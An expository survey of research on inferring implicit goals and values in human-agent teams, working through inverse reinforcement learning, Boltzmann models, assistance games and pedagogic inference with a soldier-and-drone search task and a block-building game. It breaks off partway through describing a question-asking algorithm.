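# Value and goal alignment in human-agent teams when goals are left implicit

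## Human-agent teams, values, goals and what goes unsaid

A human-agent team consists of at least one person and one partly autonomous AI system, which can be a robot or software, doing interdependent work towards a common goal. Such a team is aligned to the extent that what the agent pursues matches what its human teammates want. People rarely spell out everything they want, so the agent has to infer much of it. An implicit goal is a goal, subgoal or priority that a teammate holds but has not stated to the agent.

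Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, built one such team in a video-game engine. The participant plays a soldier who searches a town for gunmen, forty sites to a mission. A drone scans each site and reports the chance of a threat inside. A software agent then recommends either using an armoured robot for protection or going straight in. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it costs 5 points of health. The soldier makes the final decision. Both parties know the aim, which is to finish quickly and stay healthy. The soldier never tells the agent how much delay a given risk of injury is worth, although good advice depends on exactly that. (Participants did mark the trade-off on a slider before each mission, but the experimenters used the mark to score the team. The agent learned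 from the soldier's choices.)

The soldier and the agent depend on each other because the agent has prior information about the sites that the soldier lacks, while only the soldier can act. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 empirical studies, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) add that teammates divide responsibilities and keep coordinating and negotiating. They excluded studies in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. Whether a recommender counts as a teammate by that test is debatable.

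### Values, goals and preferences

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) surveys 172 papers and finds that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The survey itself puts the three on different levels.

- **Values** are the most general. They are lasting priorities, such as safety or fairness, that guide choices across many situations. The soldier may care about protecting life and also about not keeping the town's residents waiting.
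- **Goals** are concrete end states that a person pursues in a particular task, in the service of values. Here the goal is a searched town, little time spent and a soldier in good health.
- **Preferences** rank options or outcomes, given those goals and values. At a house with a 40% chance of a threat, this soldier would rather wait for the armoured robot than walk in.

Inferring values from preferences is unreliable. A soldier who hurries may be thinking of the residents or may be bored, and the goal of finishing fast looks the same in both cases. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. A digital assistant has all the precedents, in which the supervisor refused such requests, so it sends a polite refusal in the supervisor's name. The supervisor would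 have granted this request because care for the student outweighs the rule when the emergency is this severe, but the assistant did not infer that value from the precedents.

Much of the literature does not make this distinction. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 alignment papers, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on the same search task, defines value alignment narrowly as goal alignment within a task. In practice, it compares the weights that the person and the robot each put on health and time. A study of "value alignment" can therefore measure something closer to a preference.

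### What people say and what they leave to inference

Explicit communication, which includes instructions, stated weights and stated reasons, can convey what observation cannot, such as a rule for a situation that has not come up yet. But McKinlay and colleagues collect evidence that people struggle to put their preferences into statements or numbers, cannot compare enough scenarios in their heads to cover every case, and find values hard to express outside concrete examples. Even an instruction that any passenger would understand, such as "drive safely and smoothly", is very hard to turn into code.

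The rest has to come through implicit channels. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat most of what a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed them. To interpret the choice, the agent needs a model of what else the person could have done and a way to translate each option into robot behaviour, which they call grounding. How much the agent can learn from a channel depends largely on the set of options.

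When a person demonstrates a task, the alternatives are all the other ways they might have done it, so one demonstration can rule out many possible goals. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room containing a rug. The robot learns about both the rug and the destination from a demonstration, but only about the rug when a person compares two routes that both reach the destination.

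Accepting or rejecting a proposal gives much less information. The soldier who turns down the armoured robot has ranked two options at one house, without giving a reason or showing how strong the preference is. A correction, such as pushing a robot arm aside, also gives a direction, because the person chose that push over all the others available. But it reveals little about the parts of the plan that no possible correction would have changed.

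Silence is informative only by contrast with stepping in. If a person switches a robot off, the agent can infer that stopping there was better than whatever was coming next. Silence likewise suggests that carrying on was acceptable, provided the person was watching and free to intervene, so a soldier who was looking the other way has not given approval. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that the agent never observes an implicit set of options, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants.

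People also leave things out because they are obvious. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but a speaker who wanted it to stand still would have said so. An agent can recover the missing part by considering the instructions the speaker could have given but didn't. A robot can sometimes infer what people want even when nobody has said anything. If a carpet is pristine although it lies on a short cut, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot can infer that it should too, unless the carpet is new. In this example, the state of the room is as informative as a correction or an instruction.

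How a person chooses to intervene is also evidence of what they think of the agent's plan. If they switch the agent off when they could have made a small correction, they probably thought a small correction wouldn't fix the plan.

All these channels work best for preferences. McKinlay and colleagues report an argument that behaviour alone may not reveal enough about values. They also describe a study in which adding people's choices to their stated motives only slightly improved estimates of how they rank their values. At least for values, then, observing people's actions supplements asking them.

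### The modelling tools

Researchers mostly use the same few tools to turn such evidence into estimates. A **Markov decision process** describes a task step by step, using states (how things stand), actions (what the agent can do) and transitions (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action). It is "Markov" because the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the next step. In Bhat and Shi's model, the state is just the soldier's trust in the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actions are the agent's two possible recommendations. In each transition, trust rises if following the advice would have served the soldier at least as well as ignoring it, by the soldier's own priorities, and falls otherwise.

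A **reward function** scores outcomes numerically. In the search task it is a weighted sum of two costs:

$$R = -w \cdot (\text{health lost}) - (1-w) \cdot (\text{time lost})$$

The unspoken priority is now one number, $w$, the weight on health. In the simulated version by Bhat and colleagues, a soldier who meets a threat unprotected loses 10 units of health, and deploying the armoured robot takes 10 units of time. If the chance of a threat is $d$, the weighted loss is $10(1-w)$ from waiting for the robot and $10wd$ on average from going straight in. A perfectly consistent soldier waits whenever $w$ exceeds $1/(1+d)$, which is 0.59 at a house with a 70% threat and 0.77 at one with a 30% threat. A single choice therefore only puts a bound on $w$, and a decision to wait reveals more at a fairly safe house because it sets a higher minimum for $w$.

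Real people are not perfectly consistent. The usual assumption is **Boltzmann rationality**: people choose better options more often, but not always. If $r(c)$ is the reward that option $c$ leads to, then

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always take the best option. An assumption of this kind, about how a person with a given goal would act, is the agent's human model.

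The agent uses **Bayes' rule** to infer $w$ from the soldier's choices. It starts with a belief, which is a probability for each possible $w$. After each choice, it multiplies each probability by how likely that choice would have been under that $w$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the agent considers only a cautious soldier with $w = 0.8$ and a hurried one with $w = 0.5$, and thinks them equally likely. The threat is 70% and $\beta$ is 1, the value in the simulation. The formula gives the cautious soldier a 97% chance of choosing the armoured robot and the hurried one 18%. If the soldier chooses the armoured robot unprompted, the agent's belief in "cautious" rises from 50% to 84%.

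The agent might instead recommend the armoured robot before the soldier chooses. Bhat and Shi assume that the soldier follows advice outright with a probability equal to their trust in the agent, and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula. With trust at 0.5, acceptance raises the agent's belief that the soldier is cautious to only 63%, because a hurried soldier might well have accepted the advice too. Rejection lowers it to 3%, the same as if the soldier had chosen to walk in without any advice. Under this model, agreement is weak evidence of what someone wants, and it gets weaker the more they trust the agent.

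The agent's calculation depends on an accurate model of the human. If a soldier rejects the advice out of irritation, this agent will infer that the soldier is in a hurry. Jeon and colleagues concede that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Can values be aligned, or only goals?

*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023), a position paper on trust in human-robot teams, argues that goals can be aligned but social values cannot. It distinguishes goals, values and legal principles: "Principles command; values recommend; goals direct." Its example is bomb disposal, where the goal is to defuse the bomb. A legal principle might require doing so without loss of human life. Social values might favour defusing it even if someone dies, as long as that saves many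 others, while the team's own values might accept a death so long as the team can continue its mission.

They doubt that anyone can state values precisely enough for a machine to judge an action by them, because they see values as shared preferences whose meaning shifts with the context. That judgement should therefore stay with the people in the team or with those who oversee it. Legal principles and goals are easier to codify. Engineers can write down a legal principle as a constraint, and a robot can recognise a goal from a teammate's sequence of actions.

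McKinlay and colleagues start from the same difficulty but take the opposite approach. They treat value alignment as a never-ending process in which people and agents work out what abstract values require in each new setting and act on the answer. People and agents first identify the values at stake and turn them into something usable, such as goals or norms. They then calibrate by noticing and correcting misalignment, which may send them back to the first stage. The agent learns from people, who need to see what it has learned, and its behaviour may in turn change what they value. This process doesn't require a finished code of values, which weakens the objection from codification. But it depends heavily on the step from abstract value to concrete decision, which McKinlay and colleagues admit is "currently vague".

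The two camps are closer than they sound, since McKinlay and colleagues themselves suggest that agents might do better to recognise ethical dilemmas and hand them to people. The search team shows where they still disagree. Hunt and colleagues reserve for humans the task of expressing values as priorities among goals in a particular context. The weight $w$ is such a priority, and Bhat and Shi built an agent that estimates it, so a machine can track a priority as a number. It is more doubtful that this aligns the machine with a value. The soldier's $w$ may jump if there is a wounded civilian in the next house, and the number alone can't predict that change. The sceptics' position holds up if they mean that humans must judge when priorities should change, but it is too strong if they mean the priorities themselves. Their paper proposes an experiment on trust but reports no results, so the argument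 rests on reasoning alone.

### What counts as a shared goal

Both positions take it for granted that a team has a common goal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, looked at how experimenters fill in that phrase. They classified 54 studies from 53 papers by how the members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how they communicate. Five types covered most of the sample:

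| Type | Studies | How the team works |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI typically advises, then one person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work as a unit |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth, usually because neither can finish alone |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead |
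| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead |

The search team most resembles the first type. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the AI in such a team is more than a tool, since the person could do the whole task alone and makes the final decision. In the two equanimity types the roles are interchangeable, which fits poorly with the common requirement that human and AI bring unique capabilities. Enforcing both requirements would remove 25 studies, or 46% of the sample.

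They also ask what it means to share a goal with an AI, and whether the goal belongs at the level of the task or the team. Existing definitions don't settle this. In 20 of the studies the goal was to win a game, and team members can all share that goal while disagreeing about how to play. Likewise, the soldier and the agent share the goal "quick and unharmed" but may still want different things at most of the houses. Bhat and Shi therefore give each party its own reward function and treat neither as the true one. Assistance games, by contrast, assume a single reward function that the human and agent share but only the human knows. One definition that Hughes and Habli quote requires a "mutual sharing of intents", so on a strict reading a soldier who keeps the trade-off private isn't in a team with the agent.

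They conclude that a finding about one type of team is unlikely to carry over to another with almost no characteristics in common. They inferred this from the categories, which one author coded, and did not test whether findings transfer. Still, the conclusion is a reason to check, for any alignment result, who in the team could act alone, who had the final say, and at what level the members agreed on their goals.

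## Theory: what a teammate's actions reveal about their goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. The search team's agent solved a small inverse problem when it estimated $w$, the soldier's weight on health, from the soldier's choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the general problem for Markov decision processes and found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy.

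A reward function that scores every outcome zero is always among the solutions, because it makes every action equally good. More realistic candidates are also hard to separate. Suppose a soldier always waits for the armoured robot at houses with a 70% threat and always walks in at houses with a 30% threat. Any $w$ between 0.59 and 0.77 fits this behaviour, and observing more houses with the same two readings won't narrow the range. Ng and Russell suggest heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as picking the one that best separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. This yields a single answer, but the soldier's behaviour gives no reason to think it is the right one.

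### What better data can settle

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change the best behaviour. More varied observations can remove much of the rest. For example, observing the soldier at a house with a 50% threat would split the soldier's range at 0.67.

Noise in a soldier's choices also helps an observer infer their goals. A perfectly consistent soldier's choice shows only which option is better for them. If they follow the Boltzmann formula instead, the frequency of each choice also shows how much better it is. With $\beta = 1$, a soldier who waits at 73% of the houses with a 70% threat has a $w$ of about 0.65. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that if people choose with this sort of noise, an observer can recover their reward function, up to a constant, by watching them pursue it in sufficiently different environments or under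 two different discount factors (the rate at which later rewards count for less).

The person may also be slightly mistaken about the task. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour, the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as their own behaviour does. A wrong guess about how noisy their choices are only rescales the learned reward, so the ranking of outcomes does not change. The result does not cover perfectly consistent people, because identifying the reward depends on noise in their choices.

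These results all depend on the agent knowing what kind of mistakes people make, because systematic errors, unlike random slips, don't average out over many choices.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Suppose a soldier with $w = 0.7$ underrates warnings and treats a 70% threat as if it were 30%. By their own priorities they should wait, because 0.7 is above the 0.59 threshold for a 70% threat. Instead they apply the threshold for a 30% threat, which is 0.77, and walk in. An agent that assumes the soldier is consistent concludes that $w$ is below 0.59. Further missions make the agent more confident in this wrong estimate, because the soldier repeats the error.

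*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and blind spots. The agent sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can output the same behaviour regardless of the reward. So without assumptions about the planner, even perfect knowledge of what someone does in every situation does not rule out any reward function.

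A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that it doesn't help. Start from a sensible account of a person and reverse both parts, so that the person wants the opposite and is thoroughly bad at getting it. The behaviour is identical and the program barely longer. Some absurd accounts, such as a person who wants nothing and acts as they do anyway, are close to the shortest possible. A sensible account is probably much longer, since it has to record, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. (This last step is a conjecture with qualitative support. The results about absurd and reversed accounts are proofs, given a reasonable programming language.)

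People still routinely infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. An agent needs normative assumptions too, and the Boltzmann formula is one. The theorem shows that the agent can't check this formula against behaviour alone, but not that the formula works badly in a search for gunmen.

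Another common assumption is that people have finished learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that estimate a person's biases have usually assumed that the person's way of acting does not change. A soldier on a first mission is still finding out how long the armoured robot takes, and an agent that makes this assumption can mistake the soldier's beginner's errors for a preference.

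### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns a person's reward function by passively watching them act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with this approach for an agent that is supposed to help. First, an agent that copies the reward function of someone making coffee would want coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, is a poor teacher, whereas a person who wanted help would show the agent where the spare beans are.

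They propose a game for two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ and $T$ are the states and transitions of a Markov decision process, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the moves open to each player. $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on the state, both moves and the true goal $\theta$. $P_0$ is the probability of each starting state and goal, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Both players know all of this and see the state and each other's moves, but only the human sees $\theta$. Both receive the same reward, so they try to maximise the same total:

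$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The shared reward solves the coffee problem because the robot receives reward for helping the human get coffee. It also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the game doesn't directly reward teaching or learning.

The robot keeps a belief $b(\theta)$ about the goal and updates it after each human move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can act optimally using only the current state and this belief. The update still depends on the human's whole strategy, because interpreting a move requires knowing what the human would have done under every other goal.

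A good teammate may do a task slightly less well to make their goals clearer. Suppose a human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected them to act as if alone would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, the human therefore makes one of each whenever the value of a paperclip is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

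Finding optimal strategies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a planning problem for a single coordinator who sees everything the players both see and instructs them both. The coordinator doesn't know the goal, so its instructions to the human must specify a move for every possible goal. With four moves and ten goals, that makes $4^{10}$ possible instructions, over a million, at each step and for every belief the robot might hold. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. This also made it possible to drop the assumption that the human is rational. Planning over beliefs remained hard, and most games had around ten possible goals or fewer until *AssistanceZero* (2025) took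 on about $10^{400}$.

The coordinator is also hypothetical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow a joint plan, and they leave open how two independent parties would settle on compatible strategies.

### The inference ceiling

Misreading a teammate can have serious consequences even in a tiny game. In Lazarski and Fisac (2026), *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block, then the robot places the fourth. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1.

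Suppose the robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, as standard inverse reinforcement learning does. Someone who wants the wide shape must then go to the side. Someone who wants the tall shape has two equally good moves and picks each half the time. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is $b$ and the person places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{1 \cdot b}{1 \cdot b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

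With a prior of 0.25, a first block at the side raises the robot's belief that the person wants the wide shape only to 0.4. The robot then expects a score of 0.8 from adding another block at the side and 1.2 from adding one on top, so it completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot rules out the wide shape and also completes the tall one. A person who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it with either first move. This happens whenever the prior is below a third, because the belief then stays under one half.

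Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The robot can't exceed it by assuming the person is more rational, because $2b/(1+b)$ already assumes perfect rationality. In general, if a move is one of $k$ best moves for the true goal and one of $m$ for a rival goal, with $k$ no larger than $m$, the robot's belief in the true goal after that move is at most $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$. If $k$ and $m$ are equal, the robot learns nothing from the move.

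This robot has the right list of goals and may even have an accurate prior, but it wrongly assumes that the person acts without considering the robot, which would be unusual for a teammate.

### Teaching, and reading actions as teaching

The remedy borrows from conversation. If someone says that some of the guests have left, a listener infers that others are still there, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) applied the same idea to robots. The human is pedagogic, meaning that they choose actions partly for what these convey, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets the actions on that understanding. Lazarski and Fisac build this up in four levels:

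- **H0** is a person who acts as if alone.
- **R1** is a robot that takes the person for H0. This is the robot with the ceiling.
- **H2** is a person who expects R1 as a partner and chooses the move with the best result once R1's likely reply is counted.
- **R3** is a robot that takes the person for H2, updates its belief accordingly and makes the best reply.

Only R3 acts in the real task. It works through the other three levels in simulation.

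Take the prior of 0.25 again and let R1 be a little noisy, with a Boltzmann coefficient of 1. After a block at the side, R1 replies at the side 40% of the time and on top 60%. After a block on top, it replies at the side 88% of the time. H2's expected scores are then:

| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

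A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because R1 understands that move more reliably. Only people who want the wide shape therefore start at the side. R3 infers this, becomes certain that the person wants the wide shape, and places the last block at the side.

One step reveals the goal in this way if the game meets two conditions, in which case Lazarski and Fisac call it action-separable. First, every goal must have at least one best teaching move, and no move may be best for two goals. Second, whatever the goal, the person must be able to signal it while the team still scores as much as if the robot had known it from the start. If both conditions hold and the players are perfectly rational, H2 and R3 are an optimal pair, so further levels of reasoning cannot improve on them. Checking the conditions and computing the strategies takes time proportional to the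 number of goals times the number of moves for each player.

These conditions rule out many settings. Each goal needs its own move, so there can't be more goals than moves. The soldier has two options, but $w$ can take any value in a continuous range, so no single choice could reveal the weight. The office-supplies game is also ruled out because teaching isn't free there (it costs 0.02).

The result also depends on the person being very consistent. If R3 models H2 with a Boltzmann coefficient of 1, a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape to only 40%, about the same as the ceiling. With a coefficient of 2 the belief rises to 55%, and with 5 it rises to 86%. The teaching signal also shrinks as the imagined R1 becomes more reliable. If R1 always made its best reply, it would build the tall shape whatever the person did, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either move.

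### When people do not teach as expected

An agent that expects teaching may meet someone who is just getting on with the job. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: taking a teacher literally, or taking a literal person for a teacher. They prove that the second can never turn out better than the first, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. With $U$ for the payoff, the ranking is

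$$U(\text{teacher, pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{literal, literal}) \ge U(\text{literal, pragmatic})$$

where the person comes first in each pair and the robot second. Each inequality follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teacher, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would, and the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

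The blocks show the size of the effect. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape and the robot's prior is accurate. The share of people who get the shape they wanted is then:

| | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches (H2) | 75% | 100% |
| Person acts as if alone (H0) | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side.

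Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people recruited online moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants were asked only to score points. In the other, they knew that another person would watch their route and then play a different grid, and that they would earn a bonus for that person's score. Milli and Dragan then had a literal and a pragmatic robot infer the reward function from these routes.

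As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, which the theory rules out if people teach as the model assumes. One reason is that the teacher model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. In simulations with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

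A more accurate model of human behaviour doesn't necessarily help a robot infer goals. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a model that predicted the routes far better, and its inferences did not improve. They also constructed a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at identifying goals. This can happen because a model can predict well by getting common behaviour right, whereas inference depends on how behaviour differs between goals.

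Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more than literal ones to what people do, however accurate the human model is. This gives people more control over the outcome and, they argue, reduces the overconfidence of literal robots. They are right about control in the blocks example, where nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot when the prior is below a third, but a person can always get either shape from the pragmatic robot if they know, or work out, how it interprets each move.

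The reply is weaker on accuracy. If a person who isn't teaching wants the tall shape but starts at the side, the pragmatic robot becomes certain of the wrong goal. The literal robot is also overconfident after that move, but less so. Which robot gets more shapes right overall depends on how many people teach and how unusual the goal is. If the goal has a prior of 0.25, the pragmatic robot does better when over a third of people teach. If the prior is 0.1, the threshold rises to 78%. That is higher than the 70% of people whom the teaching model fitted in the tile experiment, although that experiment used a different task and a human learner. Lazarski and Fisac test their method only in simulation, so they have no evidence yet on whether people pick up the code.

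A robot can also make a person's actions more informative about their goal without relying on the person to deliberately teach it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that the robot plan a few steps ahead and steer the interaction towards states where people with different goals would act differently. For example, if a person is walking down a corridor to one of two rooms, their movement doesn't show which room they want until the corridor forks, so the robot should get them to the fork early. The robot still needs a model of what a person with each goal would do at the fork, but the model can be literal, meaning that it doesn't assume the person is trying to teach.

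### Learning a code over many rounds

Teammates who work together repeatedly might develop a shared code even if they don't start with one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for this case. In each round the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The preference may change between rounds, but not in response to the players' actions.

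Their measure, assistance regret, compares the team's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies anyone could have chosen in hindsight. The algorithms guarantee a fraction $1 - 1/e$ of that benchmark, about 63%, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. If the two agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions map to assistant strategies, the total shortfall grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 63% unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different, RP and NP, turn out to be the same. (This is a floor for the worst case, and a particular team may do much better.)

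According to the proof, the human should change strategy rarely, so that their actions keep the same meaning for long stretches, and the assistant should adapt quickly when the meaning changes. This partly solves the coordination problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open, and it doesn't require the assistant to have a model of how people teach.

The assistant uses a score in place of a human model. It observes the reward after every round, as if the soldier rated each piece of advice by their own priorities. This avoids the problem of telling errors from preferences, but it gives the assistant much of the information that goal inference is supposed to supply. The human also has to follow an algorithm that plans for both players. The guarantee excludes preferences that respond to the interaction itself, such as those of a soldier who grows more cautious after bad advice. Ananthakrishnan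 and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits in such cases.

### Is there one reward function to find?

Every method described so far assumes that the person has a single reward function and that the agent's list of candidates includes it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, denies the first assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function puts all outcomes on one scale, so if Berlin is right, the function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The agent doesn't consider this possibility, because it is uncertain only about which function the person has. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related argument that values can be incommensurable and that people construct many preferences as they go.

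Suppose the objection is right and the soldier can't say how much delay a risk of injury is worth. The soldier then chooses more or less at random, both at houses with a 30% threat and at houses with a 60% threat. Under the Boltzmann formula, an even split implies a $w$ of 0.77 at the 30% houses and 0.63 at the 60% houses, so no single weight fits both. An agent that assumes a single weight will estimate a compromise and treat the remaining mismatch as noise.

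*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) offers the best formal answer. It proves that a person who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the agent, because the person may choose differently on different days. It therefore drops the requirement that people can rank every pair of options, and represents a person by several utility functions at once. The agent also has to represent its uncertainty about these functions, so that it can leave a decision to the human when it doesn't know what they would want. The framework also allows absolute priorities, which no amount of anything else can outweigh. A weighted sum like the soldier's can't express such priorities.

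Spizzirri anticipates this kind of answer and says it only postpones the problem. The agent still has to act, so it must apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask the human each time, and asking each time doesn't scale. This reply is strong for an agent that runs a large organisation with little supervision, but much weaker for a small team with a person on hand. Spizzirri also grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for tools that are bounded, task-specific and monitored from outside.

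In the search task, an agent could treat every $w$ from 0.6 to 0.8 as an equally legitimate description of the soldier. Under all of these weights, waiting is better when the threat is above 67% and walking in is better when it is below 25%, so the agent can advise at those houses without choosing a weight. At threat levels in between, it would say that the decision depends on a trade-off only the soldier can make. If threat levels were spread evenly over a forty-site mission, the agent would withhold a recommendation at about 17 houses, but the soldier makes the final decision at every house anyway.

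## Theory: requirements left unstated because human and agent see the task differently

People don't ask for things they think will happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks an agent for a plan to get to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know the city has a metro and thinks every route passes through the city centre. They want to see the centre but have no reason to mention it. The agent knows about the metro, and about roadworks on some streets, so it plans a trip underground. The tourist reaches the museum without seeing the centre.

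The agent needs to know what the tourist believed about the city. Interpreting the request more carefully would not have helped, because a tourist with no interest in the centre would have used the same words. Research on this problem therefore uses two task models, each describing which actions are possible and what they lead to. One is the agent's own, and the other represents the person's beliefs about the task and the agent, including mistaken ones.

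### Choosing a goal by predicting the agent

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) start from how people give instructions. A person predicts what the agent would do with a given goal description and chooses a description whose predicted result they like. If the prediction rests on a mistaken model of the task, the agent may do something quite different.

New users of AI agents do make such mistakes. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had never used an agent, and they worked out what the agents could do mainly from the results. One participant expected to supply the source material for a set of slides, but the agent did all the research itself.

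Mechergui and Sreedharan's example is a household robot asked to make a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and a robot that takes the shortest route to making tea will use those. The person wanted good leaves, but forgot to say so or never considered that the robot might use bad ones. The person also suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow this plan, but it can still learn from it what result the person had in mind.

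Formally, let $\mathcal{T}(\pi, I, D)$ be the set of facts that hold after someone carries out plan $\pi$ from starting state $I$ under the rules $D$. The superscript $R$ marks the robot's version of each item and $H$ the person's. The person states the goal $G^H$ but wants $G^*$, which includes $G^H$ and perhaps more. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has any plan $\pi$ for which

$$\mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

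One such plan is enough, even if the robot would happen to choose a better one.

The person believes that their own plan, $\pi^H$, would give them everything they want. This limits what the missing part of the goal can be:

$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\pi^H, I^H, D^H)$$

The robot can compute the right-hand side by simulating the plan in the person's task model. The result includes the good leaves and also incidental facts, such as that the ladder is by the cupboard and that the robot used it.

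To find out which of these facts matter, the robot has to ask about them one at a time. If it asked "Is tea all you want?", nobody would think to add that the tea should contain water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. But they could easily say whether they would mind tea made without water.

### Asking only when necessary

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm tries to avoid questions:

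1. If the robot can't achieve even the stated goal, it reports this and stops.
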